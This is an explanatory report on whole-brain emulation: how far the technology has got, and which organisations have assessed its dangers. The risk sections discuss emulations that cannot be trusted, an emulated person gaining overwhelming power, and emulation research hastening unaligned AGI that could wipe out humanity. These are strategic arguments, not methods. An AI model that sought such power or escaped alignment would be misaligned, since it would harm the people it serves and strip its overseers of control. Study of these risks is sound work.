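# The safety of whole-brain emulation and mind uploading: who has studied it, what risks they found, and what neuroscience does about them

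## What brain emulation is and how far it has got

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying the working structure of a particular brain, whether a worm's or a human's, into software that behaves as the brain would because it runs the same internal processes. Mind uploading is whole-brain emulation of a person, usually meant to let the person continue as software. The resulting program is called an emulation, and its fidelity is how closely it matches the original brain. Nobody has yet produced a convincing emulation, even of a worm with 300 neurons, but brain mapping has become cheap enough that some neuroscientists now estimate what the project would cost and when it could be finished.

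*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the field across five species and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. It uses a distinction between simulation and emulation that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in a 2008 roadmap. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing the processes that cause them. An emulation produces the same outputs by running the same internal causal processes at a chosen level of detail. A modeller could stop at whole neurons or go down to single molecules, and nobody knows which level is enough.

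Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model, the kind of AI that learns statistical patterns in text, trained on one person's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and repeat their opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. The comparison is a thought experiment, since there is no emulation to test. Zanichelli and colleagues also say that a whole-brain model must include at least 90% of the neurons in the animal's brain.

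### From a living brain to a running model

Researchers begin by recording the activity of neurons in a live animal. Electrodes detect individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which most neurons signal, with millisecond precision, but only from hundreds to a few thousand cells at a time. Optical methods cover many more cells. Researchers engineer neurons to carry a protein that glows when calcium rises inside an active cell, then film the glow through a microscope. The glow changes too slowly to show single spikes in many types of neuron. Researchers can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light, a technique called optogenetics, and watch what changes elsewhere, which gives evidence of cause as well as correlation.

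Researchers need a dead brain to map its connectome, the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses, or junctions, where one neuron influences another. An ordinary light microscope cannot resolve anything smaller than about 200 nanometres, and many of the relevant structures are ten or twenty times smaller. Technicians therefore fix the brain chemically, remove it, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and human proofreaders correct the places where it has split one cell or merged two. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, swells the tissue with an absorbent polymer until the synapses are visible under a light microscope, but it also starts from fixed tissue.

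The last step is to build the model and give it a body. Researchers represent each neuron as a set of equations, use the connectome to determine which neurons influence which, and use the recordings to help set the remaining parameters. They then connect the model to a simulated or robotic body, so that the model's outputs move the body and the body's movements change the model's sensory input. They can compare the result with neural recordings they didn't use to build the model, and with the real animal's behaviour.

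### Fast signals and slow changes

A neuron adds up incoming signals over milliseconds and either fires or does not. Over minutes to days, its synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear in response to that activity. The update rules govern these slower changes, which learning and lasting memory depend on.

Modellers often leave out the update rules and give every synapse a fixed strength. Such a model can respond to a stimulus, and it may retain information about it while activity keeps circulating in the network. Once the activity dies away, no trace of the experience remains, because the synapses have not changed. A human emulation built this way might have the person's memories up to the scan, but it could not form new lasting ones.

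The update rules are also harder to obtain than the wiring. Fixed tissue preserves synapses only as they were at death, so it cannot show how they would have changed. In every species, recordings from living animals are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than the animal's lifespan, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial data on synaptic change in larval zebrafish. Schons, the survey's project lead, argues in the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that any viable emulation must include synaptic change, a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, and some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones. No existing model has all of these.

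### Five species

The table shows how far brain emulation has got in each species. Most of the data come from Zanichelli and colleagues, but the human-scale model and the mouse and human neuron counts come from Schons.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring map | Widest single-neuron recording | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten individuals | About half the neurons, 1.7 times a second | 136 neurons steering a simulated crawling body |
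| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished in 2025 | Over 70,000 neurons, about once a second | Single circuits; a simulated fish that holds its place in moving water |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Proofread maps of a female brain and a male central nervous system | Upper third of the brain, 8 to 12 times a second | Whole brain with fixed synapses |
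| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons | About 1 million neurons, some 1% of the brain | Patches of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, 104 neurons fully proofread | Tiny regions, in clinical patients | 86 billion simplified neurons with estimated wiring |

Mapping has made the most progress. The first worm connectome, published in 1986 after some 15 years of tracing by hand, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent zebrafish work costs roughly $100 per neuron. Mammalian neurons are larger and more branched, and Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. To map a whole brain for a billion dollars, the total cost would have to fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human.

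Recording neural activity lags behind imaging fixed tissue, and the gap may be permanent. No method has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once and fast enough to separate single spikes. Imaging of the zebrafish brain comes close to that coverage but is about a hundred times slower than the fastest neurons. Voltage imaging is faster but has reached only 25,000 to 33,000 neurons, in one fish. Microscopes can scan fixed tissue slowly, but activity in a living brain has to be recorded as it happens. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording at this resolution to stay out of reach in mammals for the foreseeable future. Researchers emulating a mouse or human brain would therefore have to infer what most of its neurons do from their connections and molecules. Schons calls that approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

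The worm shows how much can go wrong in that inference. Biologists have had its wiring for forty years, and a volunteer project called OpenWorm has worked on a digital version since 2011, yet no model reproduces the animal's full range of behaviour. Schons reckons that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, so the obstacle is data rather than computing power. The worm's head swings too quickly for tracking software to follow every cell, and its neurons also communicate through chemicals that drift beyond the synapses. When one group stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured signals across 23,433 pairs, the signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted.

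A large model can have the same weakness. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion neurons for about five minutes of biological time, running at 1/120th of natural speed. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which cannot show individual cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the number in a real brain. The run tested whether hardware could handle a network of that size, and it did not meet the definition of an emulation of anyone's brain.

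### The fruit fly model of 2024

The best case for building a model from wiring comes from the fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons from an electron-microscope map of an adult female brain with some 50 million synapses. Software had predicted which chemical each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits its targets. They described every neuron with the same "leaky integrate-and-fire" equations, among the simplest that still produce spikes:

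dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

gᵢ → gᵢ + wⱼᵢ each time neuron j fires

Here vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, gᵢ is the input still acting on it, and wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j. The voltage leaks back towards a resting value of −52 millivolts with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds, while the input fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each synapse in the map contributes 0.275 millivolts, positive or negative, to the connection strength. The team tuned only that 0.275, using earlier experiments on feeding, and took the other numbers from the map and earlier measurements. Nothing in the equations changes w, so a few tenths of a second after the firing stops, a model that has "tasted" sugar is identical to one that has not.

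When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis to feed, fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in 1 run out of 100, so the result depended on the real wiring. They also used the model to make untested predictions, including that a little-understood group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not stop it on strong sugar. Both parts of that prediction held when the team activated those neurons in live flies.

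Of the 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% agreed with experiment. Most were answers to yes-or-no questions about feeding and antennal grooming, such as whether a type of cell responds to sugar or whether activating it makes the fly extend its proboscis. The 91% does not measure how much of a fly's behaviour or neural activity the model gets right, and the team warned that the model's absolute firing rates were unlikely to be accurate.

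A large part of the score also comes from a screen of 106 cell types, only 14 of which made real flies extend the proboscis. A model that always predicted no extension would have scored 87% on this screen, while the fly model scored 95%. The fly model's positive predictions are better evidence, because 10 of the 11 were correct. Shiu and colleagues report that overall accuracy falls to 84% without the screen.

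The model failed on circuits that work by lifting inhibition, because its neurons are silent until something excites them, and inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing. It also failed on a cell type that seems to rely on neuropeptides, slower chemical messengers that the equations leave out. The model omits direct electrical junctions between neurons, as well as hunger and other internal states. It counts as a whole-brain model under the 90% rule, but it falls short of an emulation of a fly because it cannot learn and researchers have tested it on only a small part of what flies do.

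### The embodied fly of March 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, walks on and eats. Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 survey, is the company's head of engineering. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the system as a combination of published parts: the 2024 brain model, another group's model of fly vision, and NeuroMechFly, a physically simulated body with 87 joints.

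The parts run in a loop. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the software then reads a few of its output neurons, including two for steering, one for forward speed, and others for grooming and feeding. Controllers use those readings to move the body for the next 15 milliseconds, and the movement changes what the fly senses.

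The controllers produce much of the visible movement. Engineers had already trained them to imitate how real flies walk, so the brain model's contribution is closer to a command such as "faster" or "turn left" than to the motion of a leg. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body. Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each output should affect movement, and acknowledges in its post that these choices are somewhat arbitrary. The team also describes the visual input as "decorative", since it barely affects behaviour so far, and lists learning, internal state and hormones as largely missing.

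The publicity was less careful. In *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*, Wright quotes the co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross calling the fly "a copy of a biological brain" and reports the company's claim that its virtual neurons match the firing of real ones with 95% accuracy. The technical post reports no such measurement. The figure does match the result of the 2024 proboscis screen, in which the model was right about 101 of 106 cell types. If it comes from there, it measures something much narrower than matched firing.

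Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington answered with an experiment. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes how her team connected a model of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and used deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to fit the two together. The virtual fly was able to walk using the worm's connectome. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that a random network might do as well, and that without more details from Eon nobody could tell whether its fly was any better than that. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had released code for the brain model, which largely repeats the 2024 paper, but not for the new link to the body. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly",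 and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

Brunton's result is a reason not to treat lifelike walking as evidence that a brain has been copied. It does not invalidate the 2024 findings, which included a shuffled-wiring control and tests in live flies. The embodied version needs a similar control and an agreed standard to meet. *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*, from Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes emulation research, calls for such standards, with careful definitions, success criteria and validation metrics for each goal.

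### Costs and dates

Schons thinks that a well-validated emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval zebrafish's, could arrive in three to eight years with around $100 million in funding. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer.

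These are his judgements, based on conversations with experts and on extrapolated trends. The evidence is strongest for proofreading. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would need $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading alone and up to 17 years of work in all. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a tracing tool that Schons says cuts human proofreading about eightyfold, and he now puts the cost of a first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars or less. His estimate for a human emulation is less certain because it depends on costs continuing to fall. At present equipment prices, he calculates, a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, more than his central estimate for the entire emulation.

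Hardware looks like less of a problem than data. Schons estimates that the simplest kind of mouse model would need about 20 graphics processors and a human one about 20,000, though moving data between processors would still slow the models down. He doubts that AI will shorten the schedule much, because so many of the steps involve handling tissue, and chemistry limits how fast that can be done.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a brain research non-profit in Seattle, likewise estimated that emulating the fly and zebrafish brains would take three to eight years and the human brain "a few decades", but one of its scientists co-wrote the survey, so its estimate is hardly independent. Eon is more optimistic and says it will emulate a mouse brain within two years. The neuroscientist Karl Friston told Wright that the human connectome is too complex for a computer ever to simulate fully, because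 its synapses never stop changing.

Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many individuals to get enough coverage. The result would be a working brain of the species, not a copy of a particular individual's. Mind uploading is a further step and has no predicted date.

### Five dangers

Neither the survey nor Schons's essay takes up the risks of the technology. The people who do have to rely mostly on argument, since there is no human emulation to experiment on. Their concerns fall under five heads:

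- Spillover, which is the use of findings from emulation research to build more capable AI that is not a copy of anyone. A partial emulation, meaning software (or the knowledge to write it) that captures some of what makes a brain capable without reproducing the whole, might be enough to hasten artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work that humans do.
- Emulations that nobody can trust. Some researchers hope that emulated people could help with alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity would want. A flawed or altered copy, or a faithful copy of the wrong person, could do harm instead.
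- Copying and conflict. Whoever holds the file could duplicate a person, steal one or run one at many times human speed, and states or companies might fight over the advantage.
- Suffering, if emulated animals or people can feel pain or distress.
- Harm to the person scanned, whose brain the mapping destroys and whose copy may turn out to be faulty, or to be someone else.

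## Which organisations have studied the safety of brain emulation

Most of the organised work on the dangers of brain emulation comes from five organisations: a research institute at Oxford University that closed in 2024, an AI-safety group in California, two non-profits that promote emulation, and one that gives career advice. None of them focused mainly on emulation safety. They usually came to it through AI, and most often asked whether emulation research should go faster or slower.

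### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future. On 26 and 27 May 2007, the institute gathered specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology to discuss whether emulation was feasible. The 2008 roadmap came out of that meeting and lists 13 participants besides its two authors.

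Sandberg and Bostrom write in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) that the workshop avoided social and economic consequences and philosophical questions such as identity and ethics. They considered these topics important, but thought a fuller understanding of the brain would help the discussion, and expected later workshops to take them up. They include safety in their milestone for emulating a large mammal, the last step before a human. At that stage, researchers would learn how well individuality, memory and skills survive the process, and would investigate "safety concerns", which Sandberg and Bostrom do not specify there.

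In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed as a benefit of emulation research that partial results could be useful in AI, through neuromorphic engineering, which means building computing systems on principles taken from the brain. People who worry about spillover into AI now count this as a danger. Sandberg and Bostrom also proposed that researchers could emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole. A complete inventory of the parts, with the rules by which each responds to the others, might be enough, even if the researchers didn't know how the parts produce intelligence. If so, AI developers would have less to borrow from emulation research, but nobody has tested this hypothesis.

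The roadmap's practical advice was about how to make progress. It named the areas most in need of support, including handling large amounts of tissue and automatically identifying synapses. It defended studying such a speculative technology by arguing that copyable brains could have an immense economic impact, and that even an unlikely event of that size deserves investigation.

Sandberg (2024) lists the institute's later work on the dangers in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Sandberg and Peter Eckersley published a 2013 article on whether emulation is dangerous, which dealt with security and conflict, and Sandberg published a 2014 article on the ethics of emulating animals and people. Robin Hanson, a research associate of the institute, wrote *The Age of Em* (2016), which applies standard economics and sociology to a world of cheap emulations. Bostrom compared emulation with other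 routes to advanced AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He had already published a paper in 2006 on whether running the same computation several times multiplies the experience that goes with it, a question that bears on copied minds.

Emulation was always a side interest at the institute, which in its first years had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg recalls that they sometimes took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. AI safety became a major focus from about 2010. According to the closing statement quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024. Sandberg continues to work on emulation at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm.

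### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

This AI-safety group in Berkeley was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Its few talks and papers on emulation, from about 2010 to 2012, centred on whether people could rely on emulations if they had them, which is a narrower question than the roadmap's. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman examined whether emulated humans could be used as a platform for building safe AGI. In a 2010 working paper, Shulman also considered how competition might shape groups of copies.

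The reading list in EA Forum's *Whole brain emulation* includes Shulman's talk "Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?", which he gave on 11 December 2012 at an AGI conference in Oxford. The Future of Humanity Institute hosted another conference alongside it. Shulman started from the possibility that the first emulations would be unreliable, while later workshops often assumed they would be reliable.

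### Carboncopies, March 2019

Randal Koene, the founder and chairman of Carboncopies, held a live-streamed workshop on emulation and AI safety on 16 March 2019. He interviewed Sandberg; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of two organisations concerned with existential risk; and Ben Goertzel, who chaired a series of AGI conferences. Koene and Sandberg then joined three Carboncopies board members to discuss the interviews and take questions from the audience. Wiley (2019), one of those board members, summarises each speaker's position in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* and adds some opinions of his own.

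Koene asked whether emulation would reduce the risk from AI, by letting people keep pace with it, or make the risk worse. He described two ways it could make the risk worse. A single malicious person, once emulated, might gain overwhelming power, or the research might uncover the insight into intelligence needed to build a dangerous AI, which nobody would otherwise have found.

The speakers did not agree. Tallinn doubted that emulation would let people keep up, and compared the idea to helping horses compete with cars. He also raised the possibility of very capable emulations that are not quite human. If removing part of an emulation's humanity gave it some other advantage, emulation alone might start runaway growth in capability. Goertzel thought emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and expected engineered systems to do better.

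Koene and Sandberg concluded that emulation research would not necessarily do much to speed up AI. Wiley explains this with a hypothesis from the roadmap, which Sandberg helped to write: neuroscience may speed up AI by revealing the algorithms behind intelligence, but emulation can proceed from the low-level behaviour of neurons without them. Wiley himself thought the effect on AI research was unclear. The discussion did not settle the disagreement, and its most reassuring conclusion depended on the roadmap's hypothesis.

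Tallinn ended by asking for more coordination between researchers, and Goertzel wanted AI spending to move from marketing and weapons towards medicine, education and science. Neither said how fast emulation research should go. Carboncopies has since set up a group to revise the 2008 roadmap.

### The Foresight Institute, 2023 to 2025

The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit founded in the 1980s, supports technologies that it considers too early or too interdisciplinary for established funders. It took up emulation because many people had come to expect AGI sooner. The argument was that software minds copied from humans, if they could arrive before AGI, might share human values and reduce the danger from AI that does not.

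Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) records a meeting of thirty researchers in Oxfordshire on 22 and 23 May 2023, chaired by Sandberg and Allison Duettmann, Foresight's president. The chairs said the strategy could work only if AGI was not extremely close, a concerted effort could greatly speed up emulation, and the acceleration did not bring other risks or ethical problems. The participants were to review the technology, outline paths to a full emulation, assess how much they could accelerate it, and identify the strategic, ethical and safety issues.

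Most of the talks were technical, but some speakers made bold forecasts. Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, discussed uploading a human brain within five years and thought scanning every synapse would take a year and cost less than $100 million. Schons has since estimated a date decades later and a far higher cost.

A few speakers did address risk. Robert Long of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, talked about the welfare of AI systems and described emulations as an easy case because they would closely resemble humans. Lisa Thiergart, an alignment researcher, argued that technical insights from emulation research should stay confidential. She had already discussed neurotechnology with alignment researchers at a workshop that January. The workshop notes, *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* (lisathiergart, 2023), went online the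 day the Oxfordshire meeting opened, with a warning that they were preliminary.

The participants then formed groups, drew up projects and voted on them. First place and $3,000 went to a survey of methods for imaging fixed brain tissue. Second place and $2,000 went to a plan to emulate the simplest possible set of neurons and check that the copy had captured a memory. Third place and $1,000 went to a proposal to map how brain-computer interfaces, which record from or stimulate a living brain, might help with alignment. None of the three was a study of the dangers of emulation.

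The report ends with a two-page discussion that is partly about those dangers. The organisers described it as exploratory and speculative. They found no consensus on spillover. Emulations might help people to oversee AI, but understanding the core of human cognition might also bring dangerous AI sooner. They also listed failed uploads, security holes that expose private thoughts, the treatment of virtual laboratory animals and the mistreatment of conscious emulations, and called for standards for recognising sentience in software. The participants broadly agreed that somebody should update the 2008 roadmap, and they planned to publish the new one at the 2024 workshop. The third original condition, that speeding up should bring no new risks, remained unresolved.

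About sixty people attended the next meeting, in Berkeley on 21 and 22 May 2024. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, reports that the organisers surveyed them on the main barrier to emulation research. The listed answers included lack of funding, lack of expertise in neuroscience and lack of interest from the AI-safety community, but not the possibility that the research was itself dangerous.

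Participants compared several approaches to aligning AGI. "Hi-fi" emulation would start from a detailed map of the brain. "Lo-fi" emulation would involve training a machine-learning model on recordings of neural activity and behaviour, without reproducing the low-level biology, so many lo-fi models would count as simulations rather than emulations. The groups' estimates and some of the risks they named were as follows.

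| Approach | Cost | Time | Risks named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-fi human emulation | $2 billion to $4 billion | About 10 years of development and 5 of construction | May arrive after AGI; partial results may influence AGI |
| Lo-fi emulation | $20 million or more for a mouse, $1 billion to $2 billion for a human | 4 years for a mouse, 7 for a human | Abuse of brain data and models; suffering |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Over $1 billion | More than 5 years | Concentrated power; shifting values; smarter people building unsafe AGI sooner |
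| AI with social instincts modelled on the brain's | $1 million to start | 3 years | AI that can read feelings without caring about them |

Rao calls these ballpark figures and notes that the participants were not unanimous. The figures are loose even within the report, since the comparison gives seven years for a lo-fi human model, while the lo-fi group thought a comprehensive one could take 20 years. The hi-fi group considered its own approach safer than the lo-fi one, though it also saw benefits in combining them. For "brain-like AGI", a related approach that would use neuroscience without copying anyone, the participants explicitly warned that the research could spill over and bring unaligned AGI sooner.

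Six people at the meeting worked on the new roadmap, including Sandberg, Koene and Thiergart (by then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). They wanted clear criteria for success and appendices that included uses of emulation in AGI safety, and expected the work to take a few months. They also described emulations as potentially "aligned by default", an assumption Shulman had questioned in his 2012 title. In his talk, Sandberg urged the field to learn from its critics and proposed workshops on the ethics and consequences of emulation.

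The 2025 survey, which Foresight helped fund, is the closest thing to an updated roadmap. Zanichelli and colleagues started it in November 2024 with 41 other contributors, including Sandberg, and published the final version in January 2026. It covers the technology, but not the dangers, in far more detail than the 2008 roadmap.

Foresight's 2025 workshop, in San Francisco, moved further towards engineering. Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop* (2025) describes a group of 60 but names more than 80 presenters and participants, including people from Eon Systems, Google Research, the AI company Anthropic and several makers of brain implants. Sandberg, Koene and Hanson are not on the list. One of the 18 talk titles in Foresight Institute's *2025 BCI WBE AGI Workshop* (2025) mentions safety, and that talk is about using neuroscience to make AI safer. The organisers let participants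 repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. They released recordings of only some talks and have posted no votes, cost estimates or recommendations with them.

### 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours advises people on careers that might do a great deal of good and ranks global problems to help them choose. In 2022 it rated emulation a "potential highest priority area", meaning that it might prove to be a top global challenge if examined more thoroughly. Its article *Whole brain emulation* now carries the label "sometimes recommended" and describes its own depth as exploratory.

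The profile gives the most direct verdict of the five bodies on how fast emulation should be developed. It concludes with reasonable confidence that research on the governance of emulation could be important, but leaves open whether accelerating the technology would be good overall. It says that working on emulation could be extremely valuable if the existential risk from other forms of AI is high and if the research makes it substantially more likely that emulation will come first. The second condition is hard to meet, because AI has been advancing by the month and Schons expects a human emulation to take decades.

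Their reasons come from Bostrom's 2014 book, so they are hardly an independent check on the Future of Humanity Institute's thinking. The reasons in favour are that emulations might be easier to understand than other AI and might inherit human motives, and that experiments on simple animals would give society some warning. The reasons against are that faster progress on emulation could bring transformative AI sooner, that the methods used for emulation could help people build less safe systems, and that humanity might still face a second transition when other AI overtook the emulations. The authors add that emulation could create software that suffers, and that digital people who never age could keep a totalitarian order in place for a very long time.

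### Peer review, people and money

| Body | Years | Type of output | Dangers covered | Does the work continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2007–2024 | Technical report, peer-reviewed papers, books | Security, conflict, suffering, spillover | No; closed in April 2024 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | About 2010–2012 | Talks and working papers | Untrustworthy emulations, competition among copies | No current programme found; two staff members attended the 2024 Foresight workshop |
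| Carboncopies | 2019 | Workshop and written summary | Spillover, one emulated person seizing power | Yes, but on promoting and validating emulation |
| Foresight Institute | 2023–2025 | Two workshop reports, recorded talks | Spillover, security, suffering, failed uploads | Yes, mainly as funding for technical work |
| 80,000 Hours | 2022 | Web profile | Spillover, unreliable motives, suffering, lasting totalitarianism | The profile remains online |

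Little of this work has been peer reviewed. Of these bodies' journal articles, only the two from 2013 and 2014 focus on the dangers of emulation, and Sandberg is an author of both. Another 2013 article, by Daniel Eth and two colleagues, considered both the feasibility of emulation and its social effects. They sketched four scenarios and judged the most likely to be one in which people use the technology for moderately cooperative ends. All three articles rely on argument and forecasting.

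The same few people have worked with several of these organisations, so when the organisations agree about a risk, they may be repeating one another's arguments. Sandberg co-wrote the roadmap, spoke at the Carboncopies workshop, chaired two of Foresight's workshops, contributed to the 2025 survey and is an author of three of the seven works on the EA Forum reading list. Koene attended the 2007 meeting, ran the 2019 one and spoke at Foresight's workshops in 2023 and 2024. However, the participant lists for the original meeting and the 2023 workshop have only four names in common besides Sandberg's, although he writes that the workshop brought together many of the original participants.

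The Foresight Institute offers the most money. Its invitation to the 2025 meeting, *Foresight's 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025), lists $5 million a year in grants for neurotechnology and safe AI, seven fellows a year and a $1 million prize for lo-fi emulation. In 2024, Foresight also proposed a $20 million programme of grants and prizes to speed up beneficial approaches to emulation. In these programmes, it treats emulation mainly as a possible remedy for dangerous AI. Of the three grant holders who presented in 2024, one was developing X-ray imaging of brain tissue and another was modelling how a brain grows from a single cell. The third, Catalin Mitelut of New York University, came closest to safety research, because his work modelling rodent behaviour included testing how an attacker could mislead the models.

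80,000 Hours knew of nobody working full time on whether people should pursue emulation. The Future of Humanity Institute, whose researchers wrote the main papers, has since closed, and none of the other four organisations has announced a funded, staffed programme on the dangers. In 2026, writers on a web forum were still arguing over whether emulation research does more harm than good.

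## How partial emulations could speed up dangerous AI

People who worry about spillover think that research towards human emulation would help somebody build dangerous AI well before it produced an emulation. They argue that researchers will probably learn to reproduce some of what makes a brain capable before they can reproduce a whole person, and that AI developers could use the partial result straight away. Nobody has tested this by experiment, so the dispute is mostly about how brains work, how knowledge spreads and how much time is left before AGI.

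### From benefit to danger

The 2008 roadmap counted help for AI as a benefit, but people concerned about AI soon came to see it as a reason why AGI would arrive before emulation. Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, discusses this in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). He cites a report from the 2011 Singularity Summit for the view that having emulations before AGI would be desirable but was unrealistic. He explains that anyone trying to emulate a brain would come to understand its learning algorithms. Somebody could then build an AGI on the same principles, presumably before the emulation was ready.

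80,000 Hours later took its version of the worry from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The fullest version is a 2026 essay posted on two web forums. Its author, who claims no expertise in neuroscience and says the opinions are recent, argues that emulation research does more harm than good unless it succeeds almost completely.

### How the argument runs

An emulation of a person needs many kinds of knowledge, and some are much easier to get than others. Researchers can record fast electrical signals more easily than changes that take days, and can reach the surface of the brain more easily than its depths. A pattern that repeats across the cortex, the outer sheet of a mammal's brain, is easier to work out than a circuit that occurs only once. Researchers will therefore get the pieces at different times. For the fruit fly, they already have a full wiring map of the brain, but they have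 recordings from only part of it and no whole-brain model that learns.

For some years, researchers would then be able to reproduce some of a brain's abilities but not a person. The essay defines partial emulations broadly. They need not talk, think or learn. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count, and so would the tools for making one.

AI developers would take whatever was useful from partial emulations. They could copy a piece of cortex, enlarge it and train it by ordinary machine learning, even if the result no longer resembled a person. The author thinks they are well placed to do this because their job is to find uses for such ideas, and points to Flourish, a company already looking for the brain's core algorithm. Faster progress would make it more likely that somebody builds an AGI before anyone knows how to align it. The author expects that such an AGI would probably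 wipe out humanity.

The early steps of this argument have good support. But no direct evidence supports the claim that a partial emulation would make AI more capable, and the last step depends on a view of AGI that many people reject.

The author reaches such a strong conclusion because they think the main benefit would come only from a finished human emulation, a person who could think faster, improve their own mind and help prevent a catastrophe. The author considers that benefit well worth the risks, but thinks that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems (the percentages are illustrative) would be bad on balance, because it would yield AI capabilities and no such person. If p is the chance that a project finishes, B the benefit of a finished emulation and H the harm done on the way, the project is worth starting only if p × B is greater than H. The author thinks p is small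 and H is large. Someone who thinks H is tiny could accept that partial emulations come first and still support the research.

The essay's argument also depends partly on its definition of emulation research. The definition covers only research that helps to reproduce the structures behind human intelligence, so it excludes harmless brain mapping. The author thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce partial emulations soon, and aims the argument at projects whose goal is a human emulation. Such a project cannot succeed without capturing the powerful parts of the brain, whichever branch of research supplies them. The author can therefore be confident that the goal is dangerous while remaining unsure about any particular method.

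### Four ways round the problem

A project could keep its results secret until the emulation was running. In 2023, Thiergart gave the milder advice that technical insights should stay confidential. The essay argues that a leak-proof project is implausible, because a human emulation would be the most complex thing people had ever built and would take many years. Staff would move to other employers, and outsiders who learned that something was possible would have a reason to try it themselves. Byrnes was slightly more optimistic about secrecy in 2023. He thought that if complete human connectomes already existed when scientists worked out how the brain learns, very good secrecy and some luck might give the emulation's developers a few years' lead.

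Another possible solution comes from the roadmap's hypothesis that researchers could copy a brain without understanding it. AI developers might then find little to borrow. Software emulators similarly let an old program run on a new machine without anyone having to study the program. *Against Whole Brain Emulation* disputes the comparison, arguing that with ordinary software, most of the complexity is in the program and not in the emulator. A brain emulator would have to reproduce the behaviour of living cells, which is much of what researchers don't yet understand.

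Byrnes also thinks modellers can't copy a brain without understanding how it works. Nobody can measure and simulate every molecule, so modellers have to decide which details are essential, and he thinks that requires understanding the brain. He compares the problem to simulating the 1972 video game *Pong* transistor by transistor, which he says the fastest modern computer could not do in real time.

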